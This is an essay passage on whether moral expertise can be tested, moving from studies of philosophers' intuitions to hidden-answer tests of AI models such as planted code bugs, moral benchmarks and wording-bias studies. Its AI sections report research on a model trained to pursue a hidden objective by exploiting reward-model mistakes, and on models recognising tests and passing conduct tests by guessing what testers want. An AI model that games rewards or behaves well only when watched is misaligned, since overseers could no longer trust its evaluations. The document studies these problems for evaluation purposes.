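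The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and the number who will die as a minimum too. If so, they would be right to prefer the certain option when the wording is about people saved and the gamble when it is about deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts on the problem would surely know that the numbers are exact, yet the wording affected them as much as it did other philosophers.

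In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen offers another defence of the philosophers. He argues that expertise with thought experiments requires considering a case in its context and alongside related cases, which questionnaires test poorly. In a seminar, a philosopher who says that throwing the switch is wrong may have to answer a colleague who asks whether a driver with failing brakes may steer towards one person instead of five. Someone responding alone at a computer in fifteen seconds has no such discussion. This seems a fair defence of philosophy as a joint activity, but it gives a stranger less reason to trust a philosopher's first reaction to a case.

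Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) say that to defend their moral intuitions, philosophers would have to show that these intuitions differ from other people's and are less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors. In the team's experiment, philosophers' answers changed depending on whether a case was about themselves or somebody else. Other people's answers changed by about the same amount, but in the opposite direction. So studying philosophy may change someone's intuitions without making them steadier.

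Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on a website for philosophers, describes a broader test. According to the post, researchers had tried only a handful of effects on moral philosophers, and the new test adapted five well-known biases to moral cases. In one case, a man on a pier sees a shark swimming towards five people, and the question is worded in terms of either the people saved or the people killed. Some of the five biases affected the experts too, though in some cases the experts did slightly better than laypeople. This result is more encouraging than the earlier ones, but most people would expect much more than a slight advantage from a lifetime of study.

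*An empirical perspective on moral expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority of whom believe that moral expertise exists. They may be right, but they may also, like Hume's pretended judges, seldom find out when they are wrong. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) argue in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* that moral expertise is unlikely to develop to a high standard without accurate feedback.

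### Why steady verdicts prove little

A philosopher whose verdicts never changed with the order of the cases would avoid one kind of mistake but might still be a bad judge. Clara's wine scores were perfectly steady in this sense, but she preferred wine with cork taint. Someone who thinks it is always right to kill one person to save five will give Push and Switch the same rating in either order. Someone who thinks it is never right will do so too, although at least one of them must be wrong about Switch.

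These studies measure people's overall verdicts on an act, not whether they notice its details, which the cases state plainly. A person could therefore pass by applying a simple rule without much thought. Someone with more delicacy might hesitate over Switch because she sees what is wrong with both options, and her hesitation could make her more easily influenced by whatever she read last. A tester who looked only for steady verdicts might therefore rate a fanatic above her.

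A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for 20 years could also pass from memory, by repeating the answer she gives her students. Her answers would be steady because she no longer judges the case each time. To prevent this, a tester would need unfamiliar cases, just as a wine competition hides the labels so that judges can't rely on their opinion of the producer.

### Better judgment and better behaviour

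So far there is little evidence that any of these tests of moral discernment also identifies people who behave well, as many people who want such a test hope it will. Bond and DePaulo's analysis examines how accurately people judge others' honesty, but not how honest the judges themselves are.

*Teaching ethics in dentistry* (1985), an article about a dental ethics course and its tests, describes a research programme to link the abilities taught on the course to students' clinical performance. Half the dental schools in the United States had already asked for the teaching materials. Later records of 385 dental students include a measure of how well they put moral decisions into practice, but it is based on eight cases they handled during the course. A student who handles a case well when he knows a teacher will mark it may still not tell a patient about a bad crown that the patient would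 never discover.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) summarises a series of studies in which professional ethicists behaved no better, on average, than other professors. These group comparisons do not show whether the ethicists with the steadiest verdicts behaved better than other ethicists. Still, if years of practice in moral reasoning made a large difference to conduct, it would probably show up in ethicists.

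This result does not show that ethicists lack discernment. A doctor who smokes may know more than his patients about the harm smoking does, and a man may see that he neglects his mother and go on neglecting her. Whether he has discernment depends partly on whether discernment must include feeling. If noticing and judging are enough, his conduct doesn't count against him. Hume required a delicate critic to feel uneasy about the faults he notices, and by that standard the man would have to be bothered by the neglect, though he could be bothered and still not change his behavior.

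## Hidden-answer tests for AI models as evaluators and moral judges

Companies now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge writing as well as to produce it. A model can grade another model's answers, screen posts for a website or review computer code. People also ask models what they ought to do. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May says that many ordinary people in recent studies preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) suggests that people turn to models for moral advice because they project moral expertise onto them.

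Anyone deciding whether to trust such a model is in the position of Hume's bystander, because a model can sound discerning even when it isn't. But a model is in some ways easier to test than a wine taster. A tester can ask it the same question thousands of times without fatigue affecting the answers, and if she starts a new conversation each time, its earlier answers don't carry over.

### Bugs planted in computer code

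A bug in a program is a good hidden answer because anyone who knows where it is can show that it is there. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described an early test of this kind at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

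AI critics and human reviewers then wrote critiques of the code without knowing what the bug was. Other programmers rated whether each critique had caught the bug, and they did not know who had written it. In one of the paper's examples, a program should open files only in one folder, but it checks only how the file's path begins. Someone could get round the check by creating another folder whose name begins the same way.

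The AI critics caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. If anything, the test favoured the humans, since the programmers who planted the bugs were meant to choose ones that a model sometimes missed. McAleese and colleagues say better human reviewers surely exist, but these were the people OpenAI used. Models have improved so much at programming since 2024 that the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later tests face the same problem with false alarms.

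The models' critiques contained many more trivial complaints and invented bugs than the humans' did. The critics that invented more bugs also caught more of the planted ones, much as a taster who reports leather in nearly every cask rarely misses it when it is there.

Suppose one program in 20 has a serious bug, and a critic catches 90% of these bugs but also reports a serious bug in 30% of sound programs. In 1,000 programs, it would correctly report 45 of the 50 that have serious bugs and wrongly report 285 of the other 950. Only about one report in seven would be right, and a programmer who had to check them all might soon stop reading them. The critic's developer could truthfully advertise that it catches 90% of serious bugs without mentioning the false reports.

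McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between thoroughness and false complaints. They had the critic write several critiques of the same code, then chose among them using a quality score plus a bonus for each complaint. A larger bonus led to more thorough critiques but also more false complaints. Programmers working with the AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false complaints.

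False alarms are harder to count in code than in wine, because a tester who plants one bug doesn't know that the rest of the program is sound. When a critic reports something else, someone has to decide whether it is real. OpenAI's critic also reviewed answers that a human rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they said the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated only 6% of them similarly poorly. Some apparent false alarms were therefore probably real problems, although the critique may also have led some raters to find fault.

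### An objective hidden in a model

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described planting a hidden objective in a model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers trained their model to pursue high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, even where this made its answers worse for users. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective, and three of them found it.

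In this audit, people were the judges and the model took the place of the cask. The hidden answer was a fact, because the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do. The fourth team could only question the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. That team's failure is therefore weak evidence about its skill.

The audit did not measure false alarms, because the teams had no ordinary models, the equivalent of clean casks, to examine. A team that expects a hidden objective may think it has found one in any model, since any model will produce a few odd responses over thousands of conversations.

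### Moral details in a cluttered story

In a moral test, the closest thing to a planted bug is an important detail hidden among unimportant ones. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that most published test cases already pick out the important details for the model. The writer of the case has left out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, described what happened with morally loaded words such as "steal" and "lie", and ended with a question about what to do. A model that gets such a case right has shown that it can judge details someone else selected, but not that it can find them itself.

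Kilov and colleagues first gave six models 12 published cases of this tidy sort. The models had to identify the morally relevant features, say how important each was and why, reach a judgment, and say what else they would want to know. Members of the public answered the same questions, and 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public at identifying the morally relevant features. The best, GPT-4o, would have won about 58% of its comparisons with human answers.

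In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished stories, removing morally loaded words and mixing the important details with irrelevant ones. None of the models now did significantly better than the members of the public at identifying what mattered, and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won only about 41% of its comparisons. Professional philosophers, who also took part this time, did about as well as everyone else.

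The hidden answer in this apparent test of moral delicacy was the raters' consensus. The raters chose the answer they thought better, and nobody listed the important details in advance to check whether each answer mentioned them. On average, about 73% of the raters agreed on the winner, but if eight or nine people chose at random, the larger side would still average about 64%.

The researchers also selected the best of several human answers to each story but used each model's first answer. This favoured the humans, but it can't explain why the models did worse in the second experiment, because the researchers did the same in both. The new stories were unfamiliar as well as cluttered, and the raters had changed from mostly North American to mostly British, so we don't know which of these differences mattered. All six models are now well out of date, so the result is more useful as a criticism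 of tidy test cases than as a measure of what models can do today.

In a stricter version of the test, researchers would list the important details beforehand, then count how many the model missed and how many irrelevant details, such as the weather, it treated as morally important.

### Scoring models with philosophers' rubrics

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), does use lists of this kind. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote its rubrics, or marking schemes, for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone asks whether to force himself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. A rubric for such a case might give three points for considering the friend's feelings and take away two for recommending something cruel. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and together the rubrics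 contain more than 23,000 criteria.

Paying people to mark so many answers would be expensive, so a language model does it. To test this marker, two experts independently judged whether each answer in a sample met each criterion, and the researchers treated one of the two judgments, chosen at random, as correct. They scored the marker on F1, which falls both when the marker misses a criterion that an answer met and when it credits one that the answer didn't meet. Their marker, GPT-oss-120b, scored at least 76 out of 100 for every kind of answer they checked. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost 80 times as much. A marker that scores 76 still makes plenty of mistakes, though some of them will be in cases where the experts disagreed too.

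The researchers tested 14 models on half of the dilemmas and graded the reasoning each model wrote before its final answer. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those about identifying what was morally relevant, and 48% of those about weighing considerations logically.

Philosophers chose the criteria, so the answer is again based on consensus, but they didn't have to agree on a verdict. To check this, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rubrics therefore seem fair to both sides, but for the same reason they can't be used to decide which side is right. Since experts who were trying to write well also fell far short of a perfect score, a model's low score may reflect the rubric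 as much as the model.

Fewer than one in ten of the rubrics' criteria take points away, so a model can also gain by mentioning everything it can think of, like the medical student who lists autonomy, beneficence and justice in every case. In several families of models, a smaller model beat the largest one. The benchmark's makers suggest this is because the smaller models spell out more of their reasoning. They also publish scores corrected for length.

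In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. Lazar was also one of the researchers who had found that models struggled with cluttered stories. They note that the philosophers wrote rubrics while the models wrote essays, which nobody expects to mention everything. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, the models' rubrics contained 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers' rubrics did. The same models' essays had scored only 68 to 72.

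The comparison of tasks is fair, but the new figure is a hit rate. The models' rubrics contained more than twice as many points of their own as the philosophers' did, and a longer list will cover more of anyone else's points. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7%, nearly as much as the best models of 2026. Either small models have been able to identify most of what matters in these cases for years, as Zhu and Lazar think, or a list of standard considerations is enough to score well.

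Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria are too specific. The benchmark's instructions ask for points that most good answers would include, so Zhu and Lazar had one model find and rewrite the criteria that broke this rule and another review the changes. They changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This shows that much of the models' shortfall depended on the wording of the rubrics, but it is weaker evidence that the models judge well. Suppose a philosopher had written that a good answer should notice that the friend has little money and may have gone without food to cook the meal. If someone rewrote this as "considers the friend's circumstances", almost any answer would satisfy it. The easier criteria, like the strong flavours in Hume's account, hardly distinguish a good judge from an ordinary one. After the rewriting,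 Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored slightly higher than the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The same dilemma in different words

Testers don't have to decide which answer is right if they check whether a model contradicts itself, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did with philosophers. Suppose a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his taxes. She asks a model whether she should report him, and it says no. It might also have said no if she had asked whether she should keep quiet.

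In the first study of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they also had a stronger omission bias, meaning they usually favoured doing nothing over acting. In a second study, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, but the people did not. According to PsyPost, the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic cases.

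In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated this kind of test on ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million questions. A model that keeps answering "no" might favor the word itself, whichever option is listed second, or any answer that rejects what the question proposes. Huang varied these separately and measured each on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect.

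Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning first, had a bias of −0.91 towards "no". The word accounted for −0.70 of this and its position on the page for the other −0.21, though Huang flags the result because fewer of the model's replies than planned were usable. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a bias of only −0.08, which could have been chance, so a tester who only asked each question both ways would have ranked it among the best. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question asked. It leaned towards approving a course of action when asked whether it approved, and towards opposing the same course when asked whether it opposed it.

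A model can also look steady just because the test cases are easy for it. Huang uses this formula for the probability that a model endorses a course of action:

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is how strongly the model favours the course, from −1 to 1, and m is how far the wording pushes it, which is added or subtracted depending on the wording. A small s means the model switches abruptly from rejecting to endorsing as θ rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a probability. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.1. If the model strongly favours the course, with θ at 0.8, it will endorse it more than 99% of the time under either wording. If θ is only 0.1, it will endorse the course about 95% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. The model is equally susceptible to wording in both cases, but its answers show this only when it finds the dilemma difficult.

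Asking the models to reason before answering changed these biases but did not generally remove them, although Claude Opus 5 had only small ones when it reasoned as much as it could. Huang got steadier results by letting the models state their decisions in their own words and having another model classify them. These decisions agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the same options. A low consistency score may therefore reflect the form of the question more than confusion about the dilemma, but a user who asks a yes-or-no question may still act on a biased answer.

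None of these studies establishes which verdicts are correct, and Huang states that moral adjudication was not the aim. Removing a bias won't always improve a model's judgment. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that human biases often serve people well, so someone has to decide which ones a model should keep. Omission bias might be worth keeping, because a model that has heard only one side of a family quarrel may do less harm by advising people to wait.

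### Changing what matters and what doesn't

In 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, published proposals in *Nature* for testing what they call moral competence. May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter that a model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, but is competent only if it bases them on morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises their worry that a model might imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

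One proposed test varies the details of a case, including some that matter morally and some that don't. Suppose a man lies to his wife about where he is going on Tuesday evening. A good judge should view the lie less harshly if he is arranging a surprise party for her, but should give the same verdict if he is going on Monday instead. The test catches models that change their verdict with every detail and models that never change it, just as a mixture of clean and tainted casks catches tasters who always or never report a taint.

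The design still needs an answer key, since someone has to decide that surprise parties are morally relevant and days of the week aren't. Nearly everyone would agree on these examples, but a Sabbath-keeper might reasonably object that it matters whether a man does something on Saturday. Haas and colleagues recognise this as the problem of pluralism, and suggest that writing tests for different cultures may require an international effort.

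A tester can get a factual answer key by asking models what people value instead of what is right. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere. Surveys can measure what people in a country value, so the models were mistaken about a fact. A model that got every country right would be a useful guide to local opinion, but its accuracy would not show which country's opinion was better.

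*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tests whether a model's judgments meet certain structural conditions, without comparing them with human answers. The hidden answer is again consistency. A tester can do this before anyone has agreed on which values the model should have, but two models with opposite values might both pass.

### How a model can find out the answer

Neither kinsman had seen the key, but a model may have seen the answers to a published test during training, a problem researchers call contamination. May says that models have essentially memorised the entire internet, including experts' moral questions and the commentary on them. He and his co-authors therefore want new questions, written to catch a model that guesses what people want to hear. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

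Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the models may already have been exposed to the published cases used in the first experiment, which could partly explain why they did worse on the new ones. The MoReBench team planned to publish only half of its dilemmas and keep the rest private. Zhu and Lazar used the public half, and the newest models they tested came out after the rubrics, so those models could have been trained on the rubrics. But this can't explain why Mistral 7B did so well, because it is older than the rubrics.

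A model may also recognise that it is taking a test, even if it has never seen the questions. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using test transcripts and ordinary conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Newer models may well do better.

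How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on what the test measures. A critic that recognises a planted-bug test still has to find the bug, but recognising a test of conduct can be enough to pass it. If a model recognises that a story about a tempting chance to deceive its user is a test, it needs little moral discernment to work out what the tester hopes to see. It is like the dental student who treats patients well while a teacher is marking him. Tidy dilemmas that end in a forced choice are probably among the easiest tests to recognise, which is another reason to use stories that include some irrelevant everyday details.

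### What a good score would justify

McAleese and colleagues wanted AI critics to help people check models whose work is becoming too hard to judge unaided. They assumed, but did not test, that catching more bugs would lead to better-trained models, and they admit that critics might introduce consistent errors of their own. Their results support using a critic as a second reader, at least where the programmer can check each complaint against the code and has time to do so.

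Haas and colleagues argue for testing moral competence because they think it is likely to be the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale, and therefore important evidence that it is safe to use. One use May has in mind is allocating organs for transplant. He doesn't think any current model is competent in this sense, but he thinks future ones might be.

The reasoning behind this claim is sound but limited. Testers can't try every case a transplant model will be given, so it would be reassuring to know that the model responds to medical need and not to the order of the names on the list. But varying the details of a case can show only which details change the model's answers, not whether the model gives each one the right weight. In allocating organs, people disagree mainly about the weights. A hospital would have to decide how much a patient's age should count before it could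 say whether the model was weighing age correctly.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that existing evaluations mostly test whether models can match human judgments, and may not test the reasoning that real use requires. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) was an attempt to improve on this by assessing whether a model's decisions reflect coherent moral reasoning or only surface-level compliance. Zhu and Lazar, who are more optimistic about models than most, limit their claim to structured dilemmas. They accept that a model could write an excellent rubric and still fail in a messier setting, and that their results do not show whether it judges for the right reasons.

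Others object to the word "competence" itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it, whatever they score. A hospital might reasonably reply that it needs fair allocations, whether or not the model cares. But the objection has more force for someone seeking advice, who may follow the advice partly because the adviser seems concerned about her.

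Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers who found the yes–no bias, told PsyPost that people should not rely uncritically on models' advice, even though it can seem compelling. The woman with the dishonest brother sees only one reply to one wording of her question, so she can't tell whether another wording would have produced the opposite advice. But if the reply includes something she had overlooked, such as that her brother's employees could lose their jobs, she can find out for herself whether he has any employees and then decide how much their jobs should count.
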